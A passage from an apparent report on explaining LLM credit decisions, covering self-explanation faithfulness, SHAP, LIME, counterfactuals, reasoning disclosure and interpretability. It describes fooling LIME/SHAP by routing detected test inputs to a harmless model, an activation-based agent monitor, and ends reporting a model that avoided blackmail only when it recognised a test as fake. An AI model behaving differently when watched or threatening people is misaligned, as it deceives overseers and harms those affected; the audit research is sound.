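The paper objects to the assumption that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, because even a single language model can give different outputs and explanations for the same input. This is a good reason not to rely on one run, but running the model many times largely solves the problem. Suppose the lender's model refuses the Hindi application in 95 of 100 runs, and in 40 of 100 after an engineer reduces the debts. Random variation could not plausibly explain that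 difference.

Another assumption is that a model decides similar cases similarly only if its reasoning is similar. Language models can react to changes that a person would ignore, such as a missing comma. An engineer can account for this by also making harmless edits and comparing the results. If removing commas changes the recommendation as often as removing the debts does, then the debts are at best a small part of the reason for the refusal, and the system has a serious fault.

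The remaining assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each contributes independently. The paper points out that a model may ignore the input and rely on what it learned in training. For example, it may still label a review as positive or negative after every word that expresses an opinion has been removed. Yet the paper accepts that such a result can be valid evidence of unfaithfulness, because the explanation cited words that made no difference.

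The lack of independence is a stronger objection because a true explanation can unfairly fail the test when another reason was also enough for the refusal, as in Arunkumar V's public housing case. Engineers can reduce the problem by changing several facts together, but a long application contains too many combinations to try.

The critique therefore shows that a single deletion in a single run proves little, but not that self-explanations are untestable. It applies less to hint tests, in which researchers know what they added, and it doesn't address simulatability, the basis of Mayne and colleagues' result. The paper also argues that models have no access to the processes behind their outputs. The small advantage of models' own explanations is evidence against the strongest form of that claim.

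The paper instead proposes judging explanations partly by whether they help people act well. A model could give a doctor the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. This is sensible where the reader can check the evidence. But the paper concedes that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so its proposal still depends on testing faithfulness. For example, an applicant who spends a year paying off debts because of a false explanation may be refused again.

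### Training models to explain themselves faithfully

If ordinary training does not reward accurate explanations, developers could try to add that reward, but nobody has a collection of true explanations to train on. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, made approximate ones by experiment. They replaced each word of a text in turn with a placeholder and measured how far the probability of the model's answer fell. They then treated the word whose replacement caused the largest fall as the correct explanation. For "I hate waking up early", which the model classed as negative, that word might be "hate".

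They trained two models, with 7 and 13 billion weights, on 50,000 such examples at a time. Some versions learned to name the word, others to blank it out, and others to replace it so that the answer would change. An explanation passed the test if editing the text accordingly did change the model's answer. These are the larger model's results on short social media posts:

| Form of explanation | Passed before training | Passed after training |
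|---|---|---|
| Name the most important word | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Blank out the word | 11.0% | 20.4% |
| Change the word to reverse the answer | 30.3% | 59.5% |

Training on the correct answers alone produced no such improvement, so the improvement came from the explanations. It also carried over between forms of explanation. A model trained to name important words became better at changing them to reverse its answer. But results on other tasks were uneven. When the larger model judged whether one sentence followed from another, training it to reverse its answers lowered the pass rate from 24.3% to 19.2%. Only the models trained to name words improved reliably on tasks they had not trained on.

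Most explanations that named a word still failed the test after training. The test may reject some correct explanations, because a very negative post stays negative without its most important word. Only 30% to 44% of the training examples themselves passed. Doi and colleagues also play down a drop in the larger model's accuracy in sorting news articles, from 81.5% to 59.7%, after it learned to name important words. Other versions kept their accuracy.

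The experiment shows that training can make simple self-explanations more faithful. It used older, small models and explanations of a single word, so it offers little support for a provider's claim that its model gives faithful reasons for refusing a loan. A provider making that claim should be able to show test results for loan decisions in each language the lender uses.

### What deployers can see

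The model's provider determines whether a lender can examine its reasoning. Anthropic's *Thinking*, OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, Google's *Gemini thinking* and DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* are developer guides that describe what each company returns through its paid service.

| Provider and date of guide | Without a special setting | Most the deployer can get |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2026 | No reasoning on newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | A summary |
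| OpenAI, June 2026 | No reasoning | A summary, on models that support it |
| Google, June 2026 | No reasoning | A summary |
| DeepSeek, August 2026 | Full chain of thought | Full chain of thought |

The OpenAI and Google guides cover GPT-5.5 and the Gemini 3 series, so a lender using GPT-6.2 or Gemini 4 would need to check the current terms. A lender that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can keep all the reasoning. OpenAI withholds the raw chain of thought of its hosted models, but its guide *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers how to return it from its open-weight models.

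A summary of a model's reasoning is weaker evidence than the reasoning itself. Anthropic uses a different model to write the summary, so the lender receives one model's account of another model's reasoning, which may itself be unfaithful. The summary is meant to keep the key ideas, so it might omit a passing remark that the applicant writes in Hindi, which an auditor would want to see. The tests by Young and by Gema and colleagues examined full chains of thought, so their disclosure rates are weak evidence of what a summary would include.

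Asking the model to set out its reasoning in the reply may not help either, because Anthropic warns that several of its newer models may refuse. Its service returns an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the lender can send back to continue a conversation but cannot read. Anthropic doesn't offer in its guide to decrypt that copy for an audit, so a lender that expects to need the reasoning in a dispute would have to negotiate access in its contract.

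Even reasoning summaries can disappear without warning. In *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users confirmed that one summary setting was returning nothing on three GPT-5 models. A lender using that setting that had promised its auditors a summary for every file would have had blank records until someone noticed.

Any reasoning the lender obtains is more useful for finding problems than for ruling them out. If the reasoning describes an applicant who writes in Hindi as probably a recent immigrant and a higher risk, the lender has a strong reason to investigate, even though the remark may not have affected the result. But the language may have caused the refusal even if the reasoning never mentions it. To find out, the lender has to change the language of the application and run it again, which it can do without seeing the reasoning.

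## What do word-importance scores and counterfactuals show?

The main techniques for explaining an output without relying on the model's own explanation are also based on rerunning an altered application. Feature attribution scores each word, sentence or fact by its influence on the output. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have led to a different output. Both are simplest to apply to a model that gives a single output, such as a category or a risk score. They are harder to calculate and easier to misread with language models.

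### Dividing a refusal between two phrases

Suppose the Hindi application mentions two missed payments (A) and a recent change of job (B), and the model refuses it with a probability of 0.9. When engineers blank out both phrases, the probability falls to 0.2. Restoring only A raises it to 0.5, and restoring only B raises it to 0.3. Together the phrases raise the probability by 0.7, but the contribution of each depends on which one the engineers restore first.

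| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| B, then A | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The average over all possible orders is the Shapley value, which comes from a 1953 paper on dividing winnings among the players of a game. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, apply the general formula to language models:

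φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

In this formula, n is the number of parts in the input, and the sum runs over every group S that leaves out part i. The term v(S) is the model's score when only the parts in S remain. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the parts in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two phrases, each fraction is ½, so A receives ½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.45 and B receives ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.25.

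The two values add up to 0.7, the full rise in probability. Parts that always have the same effect receive equal values, and a part that never has any effect receives zero. These guarantees explain much of the appeal of SHAP, a widely used family of methods that calculate or estimate Shapley values.

The method also relies on a rule for dividing joint effects that the model's behaviour does not dictate. On its own, A adds 0.3 and B adds 0.1, so the other 0.3 comes from the combination. Perhaps the model treats a new job as a risk mainly when the applicant has also missed payments. The Shapley value splits this 0.3 equally between A and B. An applicant who reads "change of job: 0.25" therefore cannot tell that removing that phrase would lower the probability by 0.4.

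### LIME and gradient methods

LIME makes many altered copies of the input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple formula to the results. In the description by Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, it looks for the simple formula g that minimises

Σ [f(x′) − g(x′)]² × π(x′) + Ω(g)

where f is the model, x′ is an altered copy, π gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and Ω penalises complicated formulas. If g is a weighted sum, its weights are the importance scores. The user has to decide what counts as a similar copy, and a different decision can produce different scores.

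Gradient methods calculate how quickly the output changes when each input number changes slightly. In a language model, those numbers are the lists that represent the tokens. Integrated Gradients adds up these rates of change along a straight path from an empty baseline, x₀, to the real input, x:

Aᵢ = (xᵢ − x₀,ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x₀ + α(x − x₀))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the real input and its output for the baseline. One backward calculation through the network gives the gradient for every token at once, so these methods are fast. However, they need the model's weights, which a lender that rents a model through a vendor's interface cannot access.

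### What changes with a language model

Scoring two phrases requires four versions of the application. Ten parts require 1,024 versions and twenty require more than a million, so nobody can calculate exact Shapley values for an application of 3,000 tokens. *Shapley in Context* (2026), which argues that Shapley values give a sensible account of how language models assess financial text, lists the amount of computation as a notable limitation. Engineers can reduce it by scoring whole sentences instead of tokens, or by testing only a sample of the versions. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) used sampling to cut the number of model calls fivefold when explaining how four small open models classified financial records.

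Naudot and colleagues tried a different shortcut with GPT-4.1-mini, which suggested diagnoses from lists of symptoms. They calculated Shapley values within a window of three neighbouring symptoms, kept all the others in place, and moved the window along the list. The time required grew roughly in proportion to the number of symptoms, and the scores matched the full calculation more consistently than scores from deleting one symptom at a time. But this method never removes two distant parts of the input together, so if the missed payments are on page 1 and the new job is on page 4, it cannot detect that they matter in combination.

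*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) looks for such combinations directly. It blanks out random sets of words or sentences, records the model's scores, and trains a set of small decision trees to predict those scores. It then extracts the important combinations from the trees. This works because a combination that matters usually contains smaller combinations that also matter. An earlier method, SPEX, needed about 20,000 runs for an input with 100 parts, and ProxySPEX achieved similar accuracy with about a tenth as many. A lender could run the model 2,000 times for a disputed refusal but probably not for every file. The method also requires numerical scores from the model, which some vendors do not supply.

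For lenders that hold the model's weights, *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to estimate the effect of deleting each token separately. The number of model runs depends on the accuracy the user wants but not on the length of the prompt. The paper's proof assumes that the output changes smoothly as tokens are gradually removed, and the paper tests the method on a model with only about a billion weights. Because the method considers each deletion separately, it can also miss a reason when another reason was also enough to produce the output.

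Random outputs can also stop the values from adding up to the rise they are meant to explain. The calculation uses the model's score for A alone twice, once to credit A and once to work out what B adds. If the model returns 0.5 the first time and 0.6 the second, B's value falls to 0.20 and the total to 0.65, although the rise is still 0.7. Naudot and colleagues restore the guarantee that the values add up by storing each result and reusing it, but they warn that this can make the model look less random than it is. A lender should therefore publish the spread across repeated runs along with the values.

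It is less clear what the scores explain when a model writes a longer output, such as a refusal letter, because it predicts each token separately and partly from the tokens it has already written. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) gives the example of a model translating "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The French words already written help to predict "noir", but its meaning comes from the English word "black". When Nguyen applied Integrated Gradients to 120 general-knowledge questions, the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the attribution and the question received 25%. Someone who used this method to explain the word "debts" in a refusal letter might find that the preceding word "high" mattered most, and wrongly conclude that the application had little influence. Nguyen recommends stating which output the scores explain, what stays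 fixed, and which parts of the text can receive a score. For a lender, it is normally most useful to explain the recommendation itself and to score only the application and the instructions.

Some methods need only the text that a vendor returns. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) adapts LIME and SHAP by measuring how much the wording or meaning of the output changes when parts of the input change. Participants in its user study thought explanations based on one such measure were more faithful than explanations based on the model's probabilities, so lacking access to those probabilities may sometimes matter little. But participants' impressions cannot establish faithfulness, and the three models in the automatic tests are now old.

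In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) avoid repeated queries by training a separate model on a large set of prompts and responses. This model learns which input sentences tend to occur with which output sentences, and can then score a new case without calling the original model. They describe the result as observational, not causal. If a refusal letter mentions debts, such a method could plausibly select the applicant's sentence about debts even when the applicant's home district caused the refusal.

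### Why methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used these methods, and 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. The researchers also compared six methods on four datasets and found frequent disagreement across many kinds of model, although the study predates current language models. One of their measures of agreement is the share of top features that two explanations have in common, so two lists of five that share three features score 0.6.

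Two methods can give different scores even when both are calculated correctly. Suppose the probability of refusal is 0.9 if an application contains phrase A, phrase B or both, and 0.1 if it contains neither. When both phrases are present, deleting either one leaves the probability at 0.9, so single deletions give each phrase a score of zero. Shapley values give each 0.4. The deletion scores correctly imply that fixing only one problem will not help the applicant, and the Shapley values correctly show that there are two grounds for refusal. The family in Arunkumar V's public housing case is in this situation and would need both pieces of information.

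When explanation methods disagree, a lender can also choose the explanation it prefers. Krishna and colleagues showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, the data scientists either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know how to decide. A lender could avoid choosing between conflicting explanations by committing to one method and its settings before it sees any results.

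### Scores do not predict the effect of a change

A refused applicant cannot safely infer from a high score for debts that lower debts would help, as Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorem covers methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, whose scores meet two conditions. The scores must add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some set of comparison cases. And if the features act independently, each must receive the score it would receive alone.

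The problem arises even with a single feature. Suppose an applicant has debts of €20,000 and a refusal probability of 0.6, while the average for the comparison cases is 0.4. The score for debts must be the difference, 0.2. Reducing the debts to €18,000 might lower the probability to 0.5 in one model but raise it to 0.7 in another. Both models can have the same average of 0.4 because they can treat people with much larger or smaller debts differently. The score is 0.2 in both cases, so the applicant cannot tell from it whether reducing the debts would help.

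Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs exist for any model type about as flexible as an ordinary neural network. Without further assumptions, nobody can guarantee that a conclusion drawn from these scores alone beats random guessing. Even a score of zero does not establish that the feature has no effect. In experiments with neural networks on eight standard datasets, SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. Simple gradients and LIME could do better on tabular data but not on images.

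The theorem applies to features that can take many values, such as debts, whereas a phrase is either present or absent. It does not imply that every SHAP score is wrong, and the experiments did not include language models. But scores for phrases can mislead in a similar way. If the probability of refusal is 0.2 with neither of two phrases, 0.9 with only A, 0.8 with only B and 0.7 with both, A has a Shapley value of 0.3, which suggests that it makes refusal more likely. But deleting A from the full application would raise the probability from 0.7 to 0.8.

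*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports a related impossibility result for very simple models with correlated features, and suggests scoring groups of features together. The words in a sentence depend heavily on one another, which is a good reason to score whole sentences. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what you want to know, then querying the model many times. A lender that wants to know whether an applicant's home district matters should change the district and count the refusals.

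### Hiding a forbidden factor

These methods are also reliable only if the model handles test inputs as it handles real ones. Slack and colleagues showed how a dishonest company could exploit this. The artificial records that LIME and SHAP create often look unlike real data, so the researchers trained a detector to recognise them. Their system then sent real cases to a biased model and artificial ones to a harmless model.

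The biased model used only race on data about 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, and only gender on data about 1,000 German loan applicants. Slack and colleagues report that standard versions of LIME and SHAP did not identify the forbidden attribute as important in any test case, because the explanations mostly described the harmless model.

A loan application full of blanked-out words would be at least as easy to detect. An auditor can make this deception harder by using complete, realistic applications, like the matched pairs in the mortgage audit by Agarwal and colleagues. A favourable SHAP report from a company with something to hide is weak evidence, especially if the company chose the test inputs.

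### Counterfactuals in tables and letters

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed giving people a counterfactual instead of an account of the model's internal logic. A lender, for example, would look for the input closest to the applicant's real one that would have received a different decision. It might then tell the applicant that an income of €27,000 instead of €24,000 would have led to approval. This is the kind of information the CJEU suggested in Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) point out in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that in practice most programs find a close alternative, not necessarily the closest.

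A tested counterfactual must include enough changes to get the application approved, whereas a list of true reasons may omit a ground for refusal. In the housing case, the counterfactual would include both the assets and the home. Approval still isn't guaranteed if the lender changes its model before the applicant reapplies.

In a table, raising an applicant's income means changing one cell. The lender still has to decide how to compare €3,000 of income with an extra year in a job, but the change itself is clear. Suppose the applicant instead writes in a letter, "I earn €24,000 as a school cook, which leaves me €300 a month after rent and loan payments." Changing only the €24,000 makes the sentence inconsistent, and the inconsistency may affect the model's decision. Changing the €300 as well alters two facts, and also giving the applicant a better-paid job alters three. Each is a reasonable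 way to raise the income, and the model's decision could be different for each.

Distance is also hard to define for text, because the number of edited words can be a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Adding the single word "not" can reverse the meaning of a letter, while translating the letter changes every word but should preserve the facts.

A language model can write the altered letters, which avoids the unnatural gaps that masking leaves. But each proposed counterfactual still has to be tested, because it may not change the answer. Even after special training, the larger model in the study by Doi and colleagues often wrote counterfactuals that did not reverse its own answer.

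The lender should therefore run each altered letter several times, and do the same with harmlessly edited letters for comparison. A person or another program should check that the new letter reads naturally, is consistent and differs from the original only in the intended fact. The lender could also write both letters from the same list of facts, which gives a cleaner comparison but tests letters that no applicant sent.

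### Can these methods show that a decision was wrong?

Someone who disputes a refusal wants to show that it was a mistake, not learn how to get approved next time. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) examines how far counterfactuals help with this, and notes that they seem to avoid some common objections to a right to explanation. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors all give a person too little to overturn a decision. Anchors searches for a short rule, such as "two missed payments", that is enough to keep the decision the same in similar cases.

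A refusal is correct by the lender's own standard if the applicant's true chance of repaying, given accurate data, is below the lender's threshold. Suppose a counterfactual shows that an almost identical applicant with €50 more income would get the loan. If people that similar ought to be treated alike, one of the two decisions is wrong, but it could be the approval. LIME might show that a higher income reduces the chance of approval, which seems absurd. Even if this is an error, it may affect other people with similar files and not this applicant. Most models make some errors, so finding one in a similar case is a reason to investigate the refusal but not to reverse it.

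Freiesleben and colleagues identify stronger evidence. An applicant can prove that the lender used a wrong figure, such as savings of 100,000 instead of 150,000, and that the model approves the loan with the right one. The applicant can also supply relevant facts that the model never received. Alternatively, the lender can train several equally good models and disclose how they differ. If seven of ten refuse the applicant and three approve, the chance that a randomly chosen model is wrong about this person is at least 30%, assuming the data are correct. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to such evidence, including a limited chance to try other inputs, but no court has confirmed this reading.

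A lender using an LLM can correct a figure and rerun the application, but it cannot train ten equally good LLMs to see how much their decisions vary. Running one LLM ten times measures only that model's randomness.

The argument is convincing for financial mistakes, but its scope deliberately excludes discrimination. If an accurate English translation of the Hindi application consistently turned the refusal into an approval, this would not show whether the applicant would have repaid the loan, but it would be strong evidence that the language affected the decision. That may be unlawful even if the refusal made financial sense.

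### Scoring the methods against the AI Act

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, ranked ten methods by how well they might support compliance. They chose methods discussed in at least 10 of 30 recent surveys and scored each from 1 to 5 on seven properties. They had ChatGPT draft the scores, then checked them against the literature and changed every one. They also identified which properties each provision of the Act requires, counting mandatory ones fully, preferable ones at 0.75 and partial ones at 0.5. The overall score averages the results for faithfulness, robustness and, where the provision requires it, complexity.

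Article 86 concerns individual decisions, so the ranking for it excludes one method that describes only a model's general behaviour. Applying the formula to the published property scores gives these results for six of the other nine:

| Method | What it produces | Faithfulness | Robustness | Simplicity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Importance scores | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | A short rule that is enough for the decision | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
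| RuleSHAP | Rules weighted with SHAP | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| DiCE | Several counterfactuals | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| CEM | Smallest sets of features whose presence or absence matters | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | Importance scores | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP also scored highest for the Act's rules on instructions and human oversight (0.84) and on technical documentation (0.76). Sovrano and colleagues list RuleSHAP third for Article 86, but their scores show it tied with DiCE and CEM, and the ranking barely distinguishes the methods below SHAP.

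The ranking carries over poorly to language models. It summarises judgements about the literature, and the study ran no experiments on models. SHAP's full marks for faithfulness assume exact Shapley values, which take too much computation for a long application. The faithfulness marks include a perfect score for not missing any influential feature, which is hard to reconcile with the proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that a feature with a score of zero can still affect the output. The ranking survived changes of up to 0.2 in the legal weights, but the study did not vary the property scores, which are more open to dispute.

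Sovrano and colleagues say that a high score does not prove compliance. A lender could use the ranking to choose methods to try, then test them on its own model and applications. Even the best method would cover only part of what Article 86 requires. The lender must also explain the system's role in the procedure, and no importance score or counterfactual for the model's output can show whether the loan officer read the application.

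## Can a model's internal workings supply the explanation?

An engineer who has a model's weights can study its calculations as well as its inputs and outputs. Researchers who do this, in a field called mechanistic interpretability, can now identify some of the concepts a model uses on a particular prompt and show that changing one of them changes the answer. But their methods cover only part of the calculation, and much of what they find would mean little to an applicant who has been refused.

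### Reading and changing a model's activations

At each layer, or stage of calculation, a model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A concept such as "recent immigrant" may correspond to a single number, produced by one neuron, or to a pattern across many numbers, which researchers call a direction. They can test for a concept they have in mind by training a probe, a simple formula that predicts from the activations whether the concept is present. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

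A sparse autoencoder looks for concepts that nobody has specified in advance. It is a separate network that converts the activations, x, into a much longer list, h, in which almost every number is zero, and then rebuilds the activations from h. In the version that Tatsat and Shater (2025) describe in *Beyond the Black Box*, training minimises

‖x − x′‖² + α‖h‖₁

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations, x′. The second is the total size of the numbers in h, multiplied by a weight, α. A higher α gives fewer active entries but a less accurate copy. Researchers call the entries of h features. These features are parts of the model's internal state, unlike those in the previous section, which were parts of the application. Another language model usually labels each feature from the texts that activate it most. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) trained autoencoders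 with up to 34 million features on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet.

An attribution graph shows how the features active on one prompt affect one another and the output. A graph for the Hindi application might run from "written in Hindi" to "recent immigrant" to "refuse", even if neither the application nor the model's stated reasons mentioned immigration. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) calculates the graph in a replacement model, which imitates parts of the original network with components that are easier to interpret. The replacement might reach the same output through different steps, so engineers have to check the graph on the original model, for example by suppressing the "recent immigrant" feature and measuring whether the probability of refusal falls.

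Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test of this kind. Researchers asked Claude for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" was in neither the question nor the answer, but they found a pattern for it in the activations. When they replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. This shows that the model used the concept to reach its answer, which a successful probe does not show.

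### How much of the calculation the methods cover

The full paper on that work, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), explains how the researchers found the patterns. They calculated how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect the scores of words the model might write, either immediately or later, and averaged the results over 1,000 texts. This technique, called the Jacobian lens, gives a ranked list of words for each token of a new prompt at each layer. The lists are mostly noise in about the first third of the model. The basic version finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it might find "debt" but not "missed two payments".

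Anthropic reports that the readable patterns represent a few dozen concepts at a time and account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When researchers removed them, Claude lost almost all of its ability to do multi-step reasoning. It could still classify a text's sentiment, answer multiple-choice questions and find facts in a passage about as well as before. A recommendation to approve or refuse a loan may be closer to those tasks than to multi-step reasoning. If so, much of the activity that produces the recommendation could lie outside the readable patterns.

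In another experiment, researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then said the language was French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The language was affecting the output through a route that the swap did not change. The language of a loan application could similarly affect a recommendation without appearing among the readable concepts, so anyone investigating the Hindi case could miss its effect.

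Sparse autoencoders can return far more than anyone can read. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about things like syntax. Attribution graphs are more selective, but when Anthropic (2025) released its tracing tools to the public, it said the graphs only partly reveal a model's steps. It had also warned that some of the mechanisms in the graphs may come from the tools rather than the model.

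### Individual neurons are more readable than researchers believed

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders largely because individual neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an early image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Several studies in 2026 suggest that this problem is smaller than it looked. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons can describe a model's calculation about as compactly as autoencoder features, which require training a second network. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues, as a working hypothesis, that most neurons are understandable even in models with trillions of weights.

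Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire then tested one open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in detail. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in most of the network, and the model's average error in predicting text rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Using only the description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers switched a neuron off and substituted a simulation based on its description, the simulation repaired 73% of the repairable damage, at least where the neuron was strongly active.

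These are good results, but random text is an easy comparison, and a small average error doesn't show that a borderline loan decision would stay the same. The remaining 7.8% may also be a large number of neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, a pseudonym, 2026) tested 23 open models with the same 2.9% limit on extra error. Among the Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold because the largest model has so many more neurons.

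In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron adds the name "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote one of the Gospels. An automated description of what activates that neuron does not mention John, so an auditor who relied on the description would miss what the neuron does. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. An engineer might therefore understand every neuron involved in a refusal and still have hundreds of small contributions to summarise.

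### What the Barclays researchers monitored

*Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026), by two researchers at the bank Barclays, is the clearest attempt to apply these methods in a regulated industry. It studies agents, language models that work in steps and can call software tools, for example to fetch market data or place a trade. An agent that skips a necessary risk calculation can go wrong long before anyone sees a bad result. The researchers' monitor reads the activations just before each step, converts them into autoencoder features and uses two probes. One predicts whether the step requires a tool, and the other predicts whether the tool action's risk is low, medium or high.

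They tested the monitor on two open-weight models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B, using a public dataset from NVIDIA. The last two rows of the table follow from their published counts.

| | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct about whether the step required a tool | 75.3% | 71.4% |
| Correct about the risk level | 90.3% | 88.5% |
| Score for always answering "low risk" | 88.8% | 86.7% |
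| High-risk actions identified as high risk | 49 of 69 | 61 of 89 |

About half the steps required a tool, so the result in the first row is well above chance. The figures for risk are less impressive than they look, because nearly all the actions were low-risk. The monitor still found about 70% of the high-risk actions, while a monitor that always predicted "low" would have found none.

The most useful result came from a separate run, in which GPT-OSS failed to call a tool in 34.2% of the steps that required one and the probe flagged about three quarters of those failures. The activations therefore often contained evidence that a tool was needed even when the model did not call one. In the main test, however, the probe wrongly signalled a need for a tool in 225 of 966 steps.

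A simpler probe on the raw activations predicted tool need and risk better on the NVIDIA data, but Tatsat and Shater prefer the autoencoder because it gives an auditor a list of labelled features to inspect. Some labels make sense, such as those for Gemma's main risk features, which concern passwords and accounts. Others are puzzling, such as "motivation / overcoming challenges" among the main risk features for GPT-OSS. Removing the ten most important features reversed 4 of 10 probe decisions for GPT-OSS, while removing 200 reversed only 1 of 10 for Gemma. Tatsat and Shater acknowledge that these tests show what the probe relies on, not what causes the model to call a tool.

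The work explains an agent's use of software, not a decision about a person. In their 2025 paper, Tatsat and Shater described such methods as not yet widely known or implemented in real financial systems. Their own experiments used small models, and some covered credit risk and bias. Other finance research is further from regulated decisions. For example, *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) uses autoencoder features to study risk aversion in simulated economic agents.

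### Why this is hard to turn into a notice to an applicant

A lender that rents a model cannot see its activations, so only the provider could do the analysis. A lender with an open-weight model could do it, but the public tools may not support that model. According to Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen, one library for attribution graphs supported Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-1B and Qwen3-4B, all far smaller than the leading models. The Goodfire neuron work used a larger open model. Commenting on that work in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) regrets that outsiders don't know whether the techniques work on the laboratories' own models, but expects that some would.

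The analysis also takes expert time. In 2025, Anthropic estimated that it took a few hours per prompt, even for prompts of only tens of words. At three hours each, analyzing 1,000 refusals a month would occupy about 19 full-time specialists, and a loan application is much longer than those prompts. AI agents like those that wrote Goodfire's neuron descriptions may reduce the time considerably, but someone would still have to check their work before the lender relied on it in a dispute.

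Even an accurate analysis that is easy to run might not give the applicant anything to dispute. An applicant can use a bank statement to challenge "your savings are only 100,000", but has no way to challenge "feature 106,054, legal and formal language, was strongly active", which refers to a real feature from the Barclays study. The lender would have to trace the feature back to a fact in the application, such as the home district. It could then confirm the effect by changing the district and rerunning the model. A lender that already suspected the district could run this test without analyzing the model's internal workings.

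Partial coverage also creates a legal problem. US lenders may not omit a principal reason for refusing credit, and an analysis that explains only part of the model's calculation could miss one.

### The case for using it in audits

Auditors and model validators, the specialists who check a bank's models independently, are better able to use this evidence. They can spend days on a few important cases, and a contract could give them access that no applicant would get. They can also use findings that the applicant has no way to dispute. Bank supervisors already expect independent checks of this general kind.

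Internal evidence can also help an auditor decide what to test. A long application contains too many details to vary one by one, and the cause of a decision may be an inference that isn't stated in the text. To narrow the search, an auditor could compare the features active on the Hindi application with those active on an accurate English translation. Anthropic used contrasting prompts in a similar way to isolate relevant features in Claude Opus 4.6. If a "recent immigrant" feature stood out only in the Hindi version, the auditor could suppress it, then run matched applications that differed only in signs of immigration.

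A model might also behave well in an audit because the test cases look artificial. In one staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an opportunity to blackmail an executive and never took it. Anthropic's researchers found patterns for "fake" and "fictional" in its activations. When they suppressed these and related patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. An audit of outputs alone would not have shown that the model's good behavior depended on these patterns.

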